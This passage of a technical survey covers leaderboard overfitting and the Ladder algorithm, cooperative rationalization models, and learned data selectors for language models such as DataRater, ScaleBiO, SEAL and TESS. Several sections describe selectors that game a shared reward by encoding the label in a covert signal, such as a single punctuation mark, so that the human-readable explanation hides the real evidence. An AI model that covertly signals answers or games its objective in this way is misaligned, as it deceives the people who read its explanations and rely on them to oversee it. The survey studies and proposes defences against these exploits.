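Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, where only the best result so far has to be accurate. The algorithm stores the lowest loss it has released. If a new loss is lower than the stored one by more than a margin η, the algorithm rounds it to a multiple of η and releases it. Otherwise it repeats the old value, so competitors cannot learn from small changes in their scores.

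For k submissions and n held-out examples, the error of the best released score is, with high probability, at most of the order

(ln(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses each submission after seeing all earlier answers. But for 1,000 submissions and 300 examples, its formula gives 0.35 even without its unknown constant, so here too the guarantee is weak for a small set. With k submissions and n examples, no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(ln k / n).

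A second version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically to s/√n, where n is the number of validation examples and s is the standard deviation of the per-example differences in loss between the new classifier and the previous best. Suppose a new classifier corrects 14 of the old one's errors on 300 photographs and makes six new errors. Its accuracy rises by 2.7 points, which exceeds the margin of about 1.5 points, so the Ladder releases the new score. With 12 corrections and eight new errors, the margin is still about 1.5 points but the gain is 1.3, so the Ladder repeats the old score.

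Blum and Hardt tested this version against the majority-vote attack with 4,000 hidden labels. The attack soon strongly inflated the scores on an ordinary leaderboard, while the Ladder's inflation stayed within the range expected from the best of the random submissions. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The ranking hardly changed, and the few differences in the top ten were not statistically significant. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the second test shows mainly that the Ladder does not distort an ordinary leaderboard.

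The shop could use the Ladder to decide whether a new version of the selector should replace the old one, but it would have to route all versions through the same Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one competitor uses M accounts, keeping the error below ε takes on the order of M/ε³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten selectors with separate Ladders on the same photographs would be like one competitor with ten accounts.

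The Ladder cannot train the selector either, because it provides no gradient and would return an unchanged score after most of a policy-gradient selector's draws.

### Why public test sets have held up

Several studies in 2019 found that years of tuning models on the same public test sets had done little harm, which seems to conflict with these warnings. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarises work by Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but mostly because the new images differed from the old ones. The ranking of the models stayed nearly the same.

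Another 2019 study, by Roelofs and colleagues, avoided this difference between old and new data. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), it examined about a hundred Kaggle competitions with fresh test data from the same source and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that public scores predicted the ranking on the private data remarkably well. Evidence from ordinary tuning is similar, though less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overtuning in about 60% of the tuning runs it analysed and some in the other 40%.

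Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on the test set. They trained 36,000 models, and in each run they used either the validation set or the test set to choose the best of 30 random settings. Choosing on the test set raised the average test score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. On RTE, a 2,767-example task of judging whether one text follows from another, the increase was 1.3 to 2.8 points. The best model was the same either way on all five benchmarks. When they checked the CIFAR-10 settings on a separate set of 2,000 images, the advantage was indistinguishable from noise.

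From the best-of-many calculation, we would expect a small effect, since 30 candidates offer few chances to be lucky. Large test sets and many classes also limit overfitting. For two classes, the worst possible inflation from k accuracy scores on n test examples grows with √(k/n). For c classes, *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves an upper bound that is, apart from logarithmic factors, the larger of √(k/(cn)) and k/n. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason for the small effect, which is that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect using the Ladder.

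A selector that follows the hypergradient has none of these protections. Its validation set may hold a few hundred examples, and the selector responds to every small change in the loss. It also receives far more information. A single outer step in the digit experiment used 2,000 slopes, more than the 1,785 scores returned for all submissions in the photo-quality competition.

When Fregonara and colleagues used gradients to train the models on the test data itself, accuracy on that data reached 100% for images and at least 98.9% for text. A selector cannot overfit that much, because it influences the classifier's parameters only indirectly, by reweighting other examples. But the digit experiments show that this indirect control is enough to overfit, since test loss rose as validation loss fell.

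A selector that overfits its validation set can still be better than no selector. Test loss can rise from its lowest point and remain lower than without selection, and several methods in the earlier sections improved accuracy on untouched test images by ten points or more. The reuse studies are more relevant to DVRL, which receives only one score after each draw. DVRL ranked training examples reasonably well with 100 to 400 validation examples. But the majority-vote attack also needs only single scores, and DVRL collects thousands of them from the same small set.

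## Word selectors that pass the answer to the classifier

Here the selector picks words within a single text rather than examples within a dataset. The classifier reads only those words, which people can also read as an explanation of the prediction. This case is relevant because the two models train on a shared reward, and anyone who reads the selected words can see when the models exploit it.

### Predicting from a few words

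Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola introduced the design in 2016. The selector reads a whole text, such as a beer review, and keeps or hides each word. The classifier then predicts a label from the remaining words, for instance whether the reviewer liked the beer's aroma. The training data contains the labels but does not mark the important words, so the selector has to learn which words matter from the classifier's success alone. If the classifier predicts correctly from only a few words, those words should explain the prediction.

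In the version that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, use, both models minimise

−log p(y | kept words) + λ₁ |share kept − α| + λ₂ Σ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|

Here p(y | kept words) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and mₜ is 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it hides it. The first term is the negative of the 2018 sentence selector's likelihood reward. The second term holds the share of kept words near a target α, often between 10% and 20%. The third term favours unbroken phrases over scattered words.

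The classifier receives only the words the selector chooses, so it cannot use the hidden ones. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) counts this guarantee as the main advantage over methods that only give some words less weight. But the selector reads the hidden words too, and its choice of what to show can depend on them.

### How punctuation can carry the label

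*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. Suppose the selector can always tell from the full review whether it is positive. The selector shows the classifier a single comma if the review is negative and a single full stop if it is positive. The classifier soon learns what the two symbols stand for and predicts every label correctly, but the explanation a person reads is only a punctuation mark.

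The shared objective permits this because it measures only whether the classifier can recover the label from the selection, regardless of what the selected words mean. The penalties do not prevent it, since a single symbol is as short and unbroken as a selection can be, and a selector that has to keep 10% of the words can add any filler to reach that share.

The selector receives the whole text, whereas the classifier receives only the selection. The selector never receives the label, so it must first learn from the reward to classify reviews by itself. Once it can, it does the classifier's job, and the classifier only decodes its answer from the selection. Researchers call this degeneration. According to *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019), any design of this kind can degenerate if the selector is capable enough to guess the label.

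A selector needs to send very little information to pass the answer to the classifier. In one example, it shows the classifier the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other. Beer reviews average about 127 words, so the position of a single kept word could distinguish about 127 messages, and a two-class task needs only two.

A code can even earn a higher reward than a real explanation, because a few words usually contain less evidence than the whole text. Yu, Chang and colleagues found this when they gave the selector an extra input, the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text. On passages about a beer's appearance, with about eight words kept from each, accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 81.4% for the original design and 87.1% for a classifier that read everything. But the selector had left nearly all the evidence out of its explanation.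 Another classifier, trained only on the words that the selector had hidden, reached 85.8%, compared with 83.1% when the selection was random.

### Colour words in beer reviews

Yu, Chang and colleagues also tested the original design, without the extra input, for degeneration. They again used passages about appearance, and penalised the selector if it kept more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. A classifier given the full passages reached 82.3% accuracy on held-out reviews, but accuracy fell to 76.4% with the selector.

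The selector tended to keep colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of the passages start by describing the colour, so these words are nearly always available. The selector can show a colour from one group for positive reviews and from another for negative ones. In one positive review, it kept "dark-brown" and hid the "huge tan head" and "thick lacing" (the foam left on the glass), which the reviewer had presumably liked.

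The pattern suggests that the models used a code but does not prove it. Colour words may indicate how much a reviewer likes a beer's looks. A code would also not have lowered accuracy if the selector had classified new reviews as well as the full-text classifier did. Yu, Chang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to a code that fitted the training reviews but did not generalise to others. The models may also have begun relying on colour words early in training and been unable to switch to others.

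Liu, Wang and colleagues provide clearer evidence by deliberately teaching the selector a code for the answer. The task was to classify beer reviews as positive or negative about the palate, meaning how the beer feels in the mouth. Before joint training, they trained the selector alone to keep the first word of a positive review and hide the first word of a negative one. They then trained both models together as usual and compared the words the selector kept with those that people had marked as relevant, using F1 to measure how well the two sets matched.

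Without a planted code, the original design had an accuracy of 90.0% and an F1 of 65.5. When the selector's signal matched the label in 63% of cases at the start, F1 was 43.9. When it matched in 75.5%, F1 was 8.8, but accuracy was still 87.6%. Joint training did not remove the code, and an engineer looking only at accuracy would hardly have noticed it.

### Locked into a poor selection

A selector can also get stuck on poor words without sending a code, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues call interlocking. Suppose each review has two sentences, and sentence A is more informative than sentence B. If the selector happens to start by showing only B, the classifier learns to predict from B and never learns to use A. If the selector then shows A, the classifier does badly and the loss rises, so the selector goes back to B and the classifier gets more practice with it.

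They illustrate this with a game in which both models receive the same payoff, the negative of the loss:

| | Classifier has adapted to A | Classifier has adapted to B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector shows A | −1 | −10 |
| Selector shows B | −20 | −2 |

The best possible payoff is −1. But if both models have settled on B, the payoff is −2, and it would fall to −10 if only the selector switched or to −20 if only the classifier did. Both would have to switch at the same time to improve it, and alternating small updates do not make that happen.

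Their main theorem concerns the selector's loss once the classifier has fully adapted to each selection. Let π be the probability of showing A. For a fixed classifier with loss ℓ_A on sentence A and ℓ_B on sentence B, the expected loss is

L(π) = π ℓ_A + (1 − π) ℓ_B

which is a straight line in π. A different classifier gives a different line. A fully adapted classifier is the one whose line is lowest at the current π, so the adapted loss follows the lower edge of all the lines. Such an edge can bend downwards but never upwards, which makes it concave. A concave curve has its low points at the ends, where the selector always makes the same choice, and either end can be a trap.

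If only the two classifiers in the table exist, their lines are 20 − 19π and 2 + 8π. The lower edge rises from 2 at π = 0 to 7.3 at π = 2/3, then falls to 1 at π = 1. A selector that shows the better sentence less than two thirds of the time can therefore lower its loss by showing it less often.

Concavity allows such a trap but does not guarantee one. If a classifier could learn both sentences equally well from a mixture, the curve would be a straight line from 2 down to 1, and the selector could follow it to the better sentence. The hump appears because one classifier trained on several kinds of selection does worse than separate classifiers trained on each kind.

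Interlocked models are stuck at a poor solution to their shared objective, so better optimisation would improve them. It would not prevent the models from passing a code, because a perfect code is already an optimum of that objective and better optimisation would only help them find it. Interlocking also tends to reduce accuracy, which a good code does not. The two problems can occur together. Some of an untrained selector's arbitrary choices happen to correlate with the label, and a classifier that learns from them quickly can turn that chance correlation into a lasting code.

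Yu, Zhang and colleagues induced interlocking by first training the classifier on only the opening sentence of each review. That sentence is usually about appearance, and it contained the words that people had marked for aroma or palate in fewer than 1% of the test reviews. After 20 passes of this pre-training, the original design's selector chose the opening sentence in 80.5% of reviews for the aroma task and in all of them for the palate task. Accuracy was 76.8% for aroma and 75.6% for palate.

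### A second classifier for the hidden words

If the selector shows a comma, all the evidence is still in the words it has hidden. Yu, Chang and colleagues therefore add a second classifier, which tries to predict the label from the hidden words alone. The selector receives a penalty of

max(L_kept − L_hidden + h, 0)

where L_kept and L_hidden are the losses of the two classifiers and h is a margin. The penalty disappears only if the hidden words predict the label worse than the kept ones by at least h. A selector that sends a code leaves L_hidden low and pays for it.

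The table shows the results on full beer reviews, where a classifier that saw all the words reached 87.6%. Precision is the share of kept words that people had marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the selector kept.

| Design | Accuracy, 10% of words kept | Precision, 10% kept | Recall, 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.1% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| Original with second classifier | 83.5% | 86.5% | 85.2% |
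| Selector also receives a predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% | 59.6% |
| The same with second classifier | 86.2% | 85.7% | 79.4% |

The second classifier made little difference to the original design, apart from five points of recall, but a large difference to the selector that was given the predicted label and so had an easy code for passing on the answer. On the appearance passages, the accuracy of predictions from the words this selector hid fell from 85.8% to 73.6%. In the colour-word experiment, the full method raised accuracy from 76.4% to 80.4%, and the selector kept "huge tan" and "thick lacing".

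They also asked two people to guess the sentiment from the hidden words. The guesses were right 63.5% of the time with the original design and 58.0% with the full method. A score of 50% would mean that the hidden words held no evidence of the sentiment. They evidently still held some, perhaps because a reviewer can repeat an opinion more often than the word limit allows the selector to keep it.

Later results were weaker. Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared several designs and found that adding the second classifier lowered F1 on ordinary beer reviews from 72.8 to 68.2 for appearance and from 51.0 to 50.3 for palate, but raised it from 65.9 to 66.7 for aroma. On film reviews it raised F1 from 24.1 to 28.0.

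### Selectors that compete to argue for a class

Chang and colleagues discourage the selector from encoding the answer in its choice of words by training it against a second selector. To find evidence for "negative", the first selector picks words from negative reviews and the second picks words from positive reviews. A third model is trained to identify which kind of review a selection came from. The first selector is trained to help this model, and the second is trained to fool it. Another group of models does the same for "positive".

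The first selector gains nothing by choosing commas, because positive reviews contain them too and the rival can show them just as often. But if the word "gross" occurs in 10% of negative reviews and 1% of positive ones, the rival can show it in at most 1% of its selections, so the first selector gains by choosing it. The best strategy is to pick words that are much more common in one class than in the other.

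The proof assumes that the words in a text are unordered and occur independently of each other, which is not true of real reviews. In experiments with about 10% of the words kept, F1 rose from 56.2 to 59.9 for appearance and from 47.5 to 50.9 for palate, but fell from 57.3 to 40.1 for aroma. Chang and colleagues suggest that the passages people marked for aroma often mix praise and criticism, and their selector picks only one of the two. On hotel reviews, their method had the best F1 for all three aspects tested.

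They also tested a simpler safeguard, in which they trained a classifier on full texts, froze it, and then trained one selector per class to find words that raise the classifier's score for that class. Freezing the classifier prevents it from learning a new code, and each selector has no class decision to encode because it always selects words for the same class. On Amazon reviews, this gave a higher F1 than the original joint design, 39.8 against 29.5 for books and 38.8 against 31.3 for electronics. On beer reviews, F1 was lower for every aspect, including palate, at 29.4 against 47.5. A classifier trained only on full texts may respond unpredictably to a handful of words.

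### A partner that reads the whole text

Yu, Zhang and colleagues designed A2R to counter interlocking. The selector gives every sentence or word an attention weight. One classifier receives only the parts with the highest weights, as before. A second classifier receives the whole text, with each part scaled by its weight. The selector learns from the second classifier's loss, plus a penalty when the two classifiers disagree.

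The partner has always received a little of sentence A, so it can detect that A would be useful, and the selector can raise A's weight gradually. In theory, the partner's loss is convex under certain conditions, so it curves upwards and has no separate local minima at the ends. But by itself, the partner would guide the selector poorly towards a short explanation, because it performs best when several sentences have some weight. The penalty for disagreement pulls the selector back towards selections that are sufficient alone.

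On ordinary beer reviews, A2R had almost the same F1 as the original design for appearance (72.9 against 72.8), but higher F1 for aroma (70.0 against 65.9) and palate (58.0 against 51.0). Yu, Zhang and colleagues had expected this pattern because they saw signs of interlocking only for aroma and palate. Early in training on those two aspects, the original selector often chose sentences about the beer overall.

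In another test, they started each review with a punctuation mark that matched the label in 70% to 80% of cases. The mark was a weaker clue than the relevant sentences but easier to learn. When it matched the label 80% of the time, F1 for aroma was 3.4 with the original design and 53.2 with A2R.

### One encoder for both models

The selector and the classifier usually each start with an encoder, a network that turns each word and its context into a list of numbers, followed by a small final layer. In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues use the same encoder for both and keep only the final layers separate. The encoder has to process full texts for the selector, so it cannot specialise in the odd fragments that the selector may show the classifier.

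The table compares F1 after the classifier has first trained on opening sentences alone, the test that Yu, Zhang and colleagues devised:

| Aspect and passes of pre-training | Original design | A2R | Shared encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 61.5 | 69.2 | 72.8 |
| Aroma, 15 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 69.6 |
| Aroma, 20 | 11.0 | 46.3 | 70.6 |
| Palate, 10 | 5.5 | 45.5 | 57.7 |
| Palate, 15 | 1.3 | 27.7 | 54.5 |
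| Palate, 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.9 |

The shared encoder did best throughout, and longer pre-training hardly hurt its performance. The comparison is inexact because *FR* selects words, while the other two columns come from the earlier paper, where the selectors chose sentences. Pre-training a shared encoder may also have given the selector a useful start.

The shared encoder also helped against the planted code, reaching an F1 of 51.0 after the original design's had dropped to 8.8. Its accuracy was 84.8%. On ordinary reviews, it raised F1 from 72.3 to 82.8 for appearance and from 58.1 to 73.4 for aroma, but only from 65.5 to 67.0 for palate.

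### Slowing the classifier down

The same paper attributes the problem partly to the classifier learning faster than the selector, so that it fits the selector's early, nearly random choices before better ones appear. When Liu, Wang and colleagues varied the two learning rates in the original design, the selected words usually matched human judgement better if the classifier's rate was lower. The best results came when it was about a fifth of the selector's. They later developed the idea into a separate method in *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates* (2023).

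Ivanova and Ablin found the opposite for example weights, which had to change slowly relative to the classifier. In word selection, the classifier can settle on a few kinds of fragment before the selector has tried the others. So a rule about which model should be slower doesn't transfer from one design to another.

Training the models in turn avoids the race. Li, Antognini and Faltings (2022), in *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification*, do this for a selector that has to find a separate passage for each of five aspects of a beer:

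1. Both models train together on the overall label, with an extra loss that rewards passages for different aspects for being different.
2. A new selector replaces the old one and trains on the extra loss alone, while the classifier stays frozen.
3. The selector stays frozen and the classifier trains on its selections.

The second stage doesn't use the labels, so training doesn't reward the selector for encoding them. With short passages, average F1 rose from 34.4 to 46.5, while accuracy barely changed (from 90.9% to 90.6%). With longer passages, F1 rose less, from 42.4 to 45.6. The method relies on contrasts between several aspects, so it would not work for a task with a single explanation.

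### What the remedies leave open

Several of these remedies reduce the exploit but do not rule it out. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Zheng and colleagues (2022) that degeneration is more complex than researchers had assumed and that some of the proposed methods are not guaranteed to prevent it. Li and colleagues similarly say that A2R is not guaranteed to prevent interlocking. In the hardest palate test, A2R's selector still chose the opening sentence in 97% of reviews.

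Judging from their designs, these methods still have gaps. A second classifier checks that the hidden words contain little evidence, but it doesn't check what the first classifier uses. A selector could show the real evidence together with a code, and the first classifier could rely on the code. In A2R, the penalty for disagreement would also fall if the selector encoded the partner's prediction in its choice of words.

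*FR* gives a proof that, at the optimum, its classifier produces the same output for all uninformative selections and so cannot read a code. However, one step of the proof is invalid. It treats two selections as identical because they lead to the same prediction, but different words can lead to the same label. The good results with the planted code are therefore better evidence for the shared encoder than the theorem is.

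### A link that was not in the data

The punctuation mark in Yu, Zhang and colleagues' test was a misleading clue already in the dataset. Liu, Niu and colleagues show how selection can create such a clue in a clean dataset. Suppose 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews all contain a full stop, so its presence doesn't help predict the label. If the selector happens to keep the full stop in 600 of the positive reviews and 400 of the negative ones, 60% of the selections with a full stop are positive.

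The classifier sees only the selections, so it learns that a full stop is a sign of a positive review. The selector then gets a higher reward for keeping full stops in positive reviews and hiding them in negative ones, which strengthens the link. This is a feedback loop that can begin with an accident and end with a code. In symbols, the label Y and the pattern T are independent in the data, so P(Y | T) = P(Y), but they need not be independent once a particular selector g has chosen the words:

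P(Y | T, g) ≠ P(Y)

Earlier methods treated the selected words and their labels as if they were a fair sample from the data. Cleaning the dataset cannot correct this mistake, because the selection of words introduces the bias afterwards.

To support the argument, Liu, Niu and colleagues trained a selector with only the penalties on length and continuity, so that it chose about 10% of each review without regard to the label. A classifier trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the aroma training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the first classifier had learned meaningless patterns.

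This experiment shows how easily a classifier can fit such fragments, but it is weaker evidence that the selector created a systematic link. If the selector had applied a consistent code to the validation reviews too, the first classifier should have done well on them, but it did not. It may have just memorised the training fragments. The 58% may also underestimate the sentiment in the fragments, because the second classifier had never trained on fragments. Joint training adds the missing step by rewarding the selector for making an accidental link consistent.

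### Attack and correct

Their remedy, A2I, adds an attacker, a second selector that picks words from each review to make the classifier predict the opposite label. With a negative review, this is easy if the classifier has learned that a full stop means "positive", because negative reviews contain full stops too. It is harder if the classifier relies on phrases such as "smells wonderful", which rarely appear in negative reviews.

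The models then train in alternation:

1. The attacker learns to pick words that flip the classifier's prediction.
2. The selector and the classifier train as usual, and the classifier also learns to give both labels a probability of 50% when it sees the attacker's words.

The second step teaches the classifier that a full stop means nothing, so the selector no longer gains by showing it.

A negative review may also contain real praise, and the correction would then teach the classifier to ignore genuine evidence. Liu, Niu and colleagues calculate how far this can go. Suppose a positive phrase occurs in a share P₁ of positive reviews and P₂ of negative ones, and both the selector and the attacker always find it. The classifier's probability of "positive" for that phrase settles at

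1 − P₂ / (2(P₁ + P₂))

If the phrase is three times as common in positive reviews, this is 87.5%. If it is equally common in positive and negative reviews, this is 75%. In both cases the classifier still predicts the right label, though the correction makes it less confident.

The table shows F1 with about 10% of the words kept:

| Reviews and aspect | Original design | With A2I | Shared encoder | With A2I |
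|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer, aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

F1 also rose in all twelve comparisons on beer reviews with 20% or 30% of the words kept. The gains were generally smaller in models that already had the shared encoder, which suggests that the two remedies partly address the same problem. All the text experiments used a single random seed, so small differences such as 57.1 against 57.3 mean little. Luck is unlikely to explain the overall improvement, though, because it was consistent across settings.

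Larger encoders did not improve the explanations. With BERT, a pre-trained language model, the original design's F1 on the three beer aspects ranged from 20.0 to 27.6 at the same length. A more capable selector should find a code more easily, but those experiments also dropped the penalty on scattered words, so the cause is unclear. A2I raised the shared encoder's F1 with BERT by 2.4 to 7.2 points.

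The attacker can also test the classifier. It flipped a very high share of predictions in the original design. With the correction, it succeeded about half the time, as it would if the classifier were guessing. The high rate suggests that the original classifier had learned arbitrary patterns, although some successful attacks may have used real opinions from mixed reviews. The lower rate shows that the corrected classifier no longer responds to the patterns this attacker can find, but a selector might still use a code that the attacker has missed.

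## Learned data selectors for large language models

Selectors for language models again choose whole texts, from pools ranging from a few thousand instructions to billions of words of web pages. The language model replaces the classifier, and its size means that every update of the selector takes a lot of computation. Researchers have reduced this computation either by differentiating through only a few training steps or by comparing two losses instead of computing the derivative.

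### DataRater: differentiating through training

Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, differentiate through training directly. Their selector is a network with 50 million parameters that reads a text and gives it a score. It trains together with language models of 400 million parameters. In each round:

1. The selector scores a batch of 128 training texts. A softmax turns the scores rᵢ into weights that add up to 1, wᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ).
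2. The language model takes a training step on the weighted texts, then a second step on a new batch.
3. The method measures the language model's loss on 128 held-out texts.
4. It differentiates this loss back through both steps and adjusts the selector's parameters to lower it.

The last step involves second derivatives, which Calian and colleagues made practical to compute with a memory-saving technique. They tried looking up to eight steps ahead, but looking two steps ahead worked about as well.

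Eight language models go through these rounds in parallel, each producing a gradient for the selector. The method passes each gradient through a separate optimiser, then averages the eight updates. It also occasionally resets a language model to random parameters, so the selector has to find texts that help models at different stages of training, and no single model's quirks dominate the signal. After 8,000 rounds, Calian and colleagues discarded the language models and used the selector to filter data for training new ones from scratch. To drop 75% of the data, for instance, the selector scores 512 texts and keeps the best 128.

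The held-out texts came from the same dataset as the training texts, so nobody had to supply examples of good writing. The selector learned which texts help a model learn the whole dataset faster. Calian and colleagues trained a separate selector for each of three datasets and chose what share of the data to drop by testing five values on a small model. The table shows results for models with a billion parameters, without and with the filter. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a short description.

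| Dataset | Share dropped | Loss on held-out text | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (least cleaned) | 75% | 2.08 → 2.03 | 41.5% → 46.2% |
| C4/noclean | 50% | 1.64 → 1.59 | 35.0% → 36.9% |
| C4 (most cleaned) | 10% | 2.64 → 2.63 | 50.3% → 50.8% |

Across the three datasets, four model sizes and seven measures, the filter improved 73 of 84 results. The largest models matched those trained on unfiltered data with up to 46.6% less compute, including the compute used to score the texts. Training the selector takes another 58.4% of the compute for one such model, so in the best case it saves compute overall once a second model is trained.

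The texts with the lowest scores in the Pile included wrongly encoded characters, scanning errors, long blank stretches, tables of numbers and private encryption keys. Most people would discard these. But the selector also gave low scores to text in languages other than English. Over 97% of the Pile is English, so a well-written page in another language does little to lower the average held-out loss. Calian and colleagues warn that a selector can amplify such gaps in the held-out data.

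C4 is a version of C4/noclean that engineers cleaned with an older method, hand-written rules. In the same table, a model trained on C4 without the selector reached 50.3% on HellaSwag, compared with 36.9% for one trained on C4/noclean with the selector. The comparison is not quite fair to DataRater, whose objective was to learn C4/noclean faster, including the text that the rules would remove. But it shows how much the results depend on the choice of held-out text.

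### ScaleBiO and SEAL: comparing two losses

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleBiO*, avoid second derivatives altogether. The bilevel formula requires a model that fits the weighted training data as well as possible. ScaleBiO turns this requirement into a penalty and trains two language models. The plain model learns from the weighted training texts alone. The guided model learns from the same texts and from the validation set. With pᵢ as text i's share of the total weight, the objective is

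L_val(guided) + α Σ pᵢ [ℓᵢ(guided) − ℓᵢ(plain)]

The sum measures how much worse the guided model fits the training texts than the plain model does, and α sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. As α grows, the solution approaches that of the original problem, at least under curvature assumptions that neural networks do not meet. The method needs only the two models' losses on each text to update the weights.

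As published, ScaleBiO assigns one weight to each data source, such as a collection of coding exercises, not to individual texts. In a small test, the validation set was 60% Chinese and 40% English while the training data was half and half, and the learned weights came out close to 60:40. In a larger test, the method set how many of the 20,000 training examples came from each of ten sources. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture solved 87.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% when every source had the same weight. With only ten weights to learn, the selector has little capacity to overfit, but it cannot remove a bad example from a good source. The weights also differed considerably between model families, so a mixture that suits one family may not suit another.

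*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea with one weight per example. It is meant to keep a safe model safe when someone fine-tunes it on data that may include harmful answers, so the validation set consists of safe responses. Most of the experiments leave out the plain model to save memory, on the assumption that a large enough model could bring its loss on every training example close to zero. The plain model's loss then drops out of the formula, and an example loses weight in proportion to the guided model's loss on it, so a harmless but difficult text would also lose weight. This is close to the low-loss rule, except that safe data partly steers the model that computes the loss.

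Shen and colleagues tested SEAL on 112,000 instructions, of which 22,000 were potentially unsafe, and kept 80%. GPT-4 then compared each fine-tuned model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data. On harmful requests, it preferred the Llama model fine-tuned on SEAL's selection in 69% of cases, compared with 56% for one fine-tuned on a random 80%. The advantage depended on how much data they kept. When selectors trained on smaller models kept only 20% of the data, safety improved by about 14 points over full fine-tuning, but a random 20% improved it by 15, because fine-tuning on less data does less damage to safety whichever examples remain.

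### Why the scores sink

ScaleBiO and SEAL learn weights for a fixed list of sources or examples, so the weights can't be applied to new ones. To extend these methods, engineers could train a network on a small sample to compute a weight from a text's features, then apply it to a large pool. Du, Li and Yang tried this with ScaleBiO's objective and found that the network got worse the longer it trained.

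Their explanation starts from the difference between the two losses. Call it the value of text i:

vᵢ = ℓᵢ(plain) − ℓᵢ(guided)

If the plain model's loss on a text is 2.1 and the guided model's is 1.6, the value is 0.5. Training on the validation set has made this text easier to predict, so the text probably has something in common with that set. A single small gradient step of size η on the validation loss lowers the loss on text i by about η g_val · gᵢ, so the value for such a step is proportional to the alignment from the section on example weights.

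With both models fixed, the part of the objective that depends on the weights is −α v̄, where v̄ = Σ wⱼvⱼ / S is the weighted average value and S is the sum of the weights. The quotient rule gives

∂v̄/∂wᵢ = vᵢ/S − Σ wⱼvⱼ/S² = (vᵢ − v̄)/S

Texts compete for weight as examples do, but with values in place of alignments. A text gains weight only while its value is above the current average, which keeps rising. Because the values are fixed, the one-hot theorem in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* applies.

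The total weight shrinks as well. Before any weight reaches its lower limit, the changes to all N weights add up to a multiple of

(N/S)(v_mean − v̄)

where v_mean is the ordinary, unweighted average. As soon as the selector favours valuable texts, v̄ is higher than v_mean and the total starts to fall. The better the selector does by its own objective, the faster it pushes most scores towards zero.

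The selector in this study can misorder texts that have little influence on its training. It ends in a logistic function, and the derivative of v̄ with respect to that function's input for text i is pᵢ(1 − wᵢ)(vᵢ − v̄), which is close to zero when the text's share pᵢ is tiny. If the selector puts two such texts in the wrong order, training hardly corrects it, and updates for the few texts with large shares can disturb the order further. Low scores alone would not ruin the ranking, since 0.0002 is still more than 0.0001.

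### Finding the unsafe examples

Du and colleagues mixed 2,575 school mathematics problems with 1,125 unsafe examples, each a harmful request with a harmful answer. The validation set held 100 harmful requests paired with refusals. After each stage of training, the researchers took the 1,125 examples the selector scored lowest and counted how many were unsafe. With a random ranking, about 30% of them would be. They repeated the count on a second set with the same mix of examples, which the selector had never seen.

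With ScaleBiO's objective and joint training, accuracy first rose and then fell to around 60% on both sets. Most scores dropped towards zero, as the derivation predicts. Even the highest score eventually fell, because a shared network gives similar texts similar scores.

They then trained both language models first, froze them, and trained only the selector with the same objective. Accuracy was high from the start, presumably because finished models give better values, but it later declined in much the same way. Training the selector separately therefore does not fix the problem, which comes from what the objective rewards.

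Stopping when accuracy peaks would avoid most of the damage. In this experiment, the researchers knew which examples were unsafe and could see when that happened, but an engineer with a real dataset would have to find the peak by trial and error.

### Matching each text's value

Du and colleagues replace the objective with one that gives every text its own target. Their method, TESS, runs in separate stages:

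1. The plain model trains on the training set, with equal weights for all examples.
2. The guided model trains on the validation loss plus α times the loss on the same training set.
3. Both models stay fixed from here on. The method computes the value vᵢ of every training example from their losses.
4. The selector learns to predict these values by minimising the mean squared error, (1/N) Σ (s(xᵢ) − vᵢ)², where s(xᵢ) is its score for example i.
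5. The finished selector scores any other texts, and a new language model trains on the chosen ones.

The derivative of the squared error with respect to the score of example i is 2(s(xᵢ) − vᵢ)/N, which contains no average over the other examples. A text with a value of 0.4 should get a score of 0.4, even if another text has a value of 0.6, and the derivative is zero when it does.

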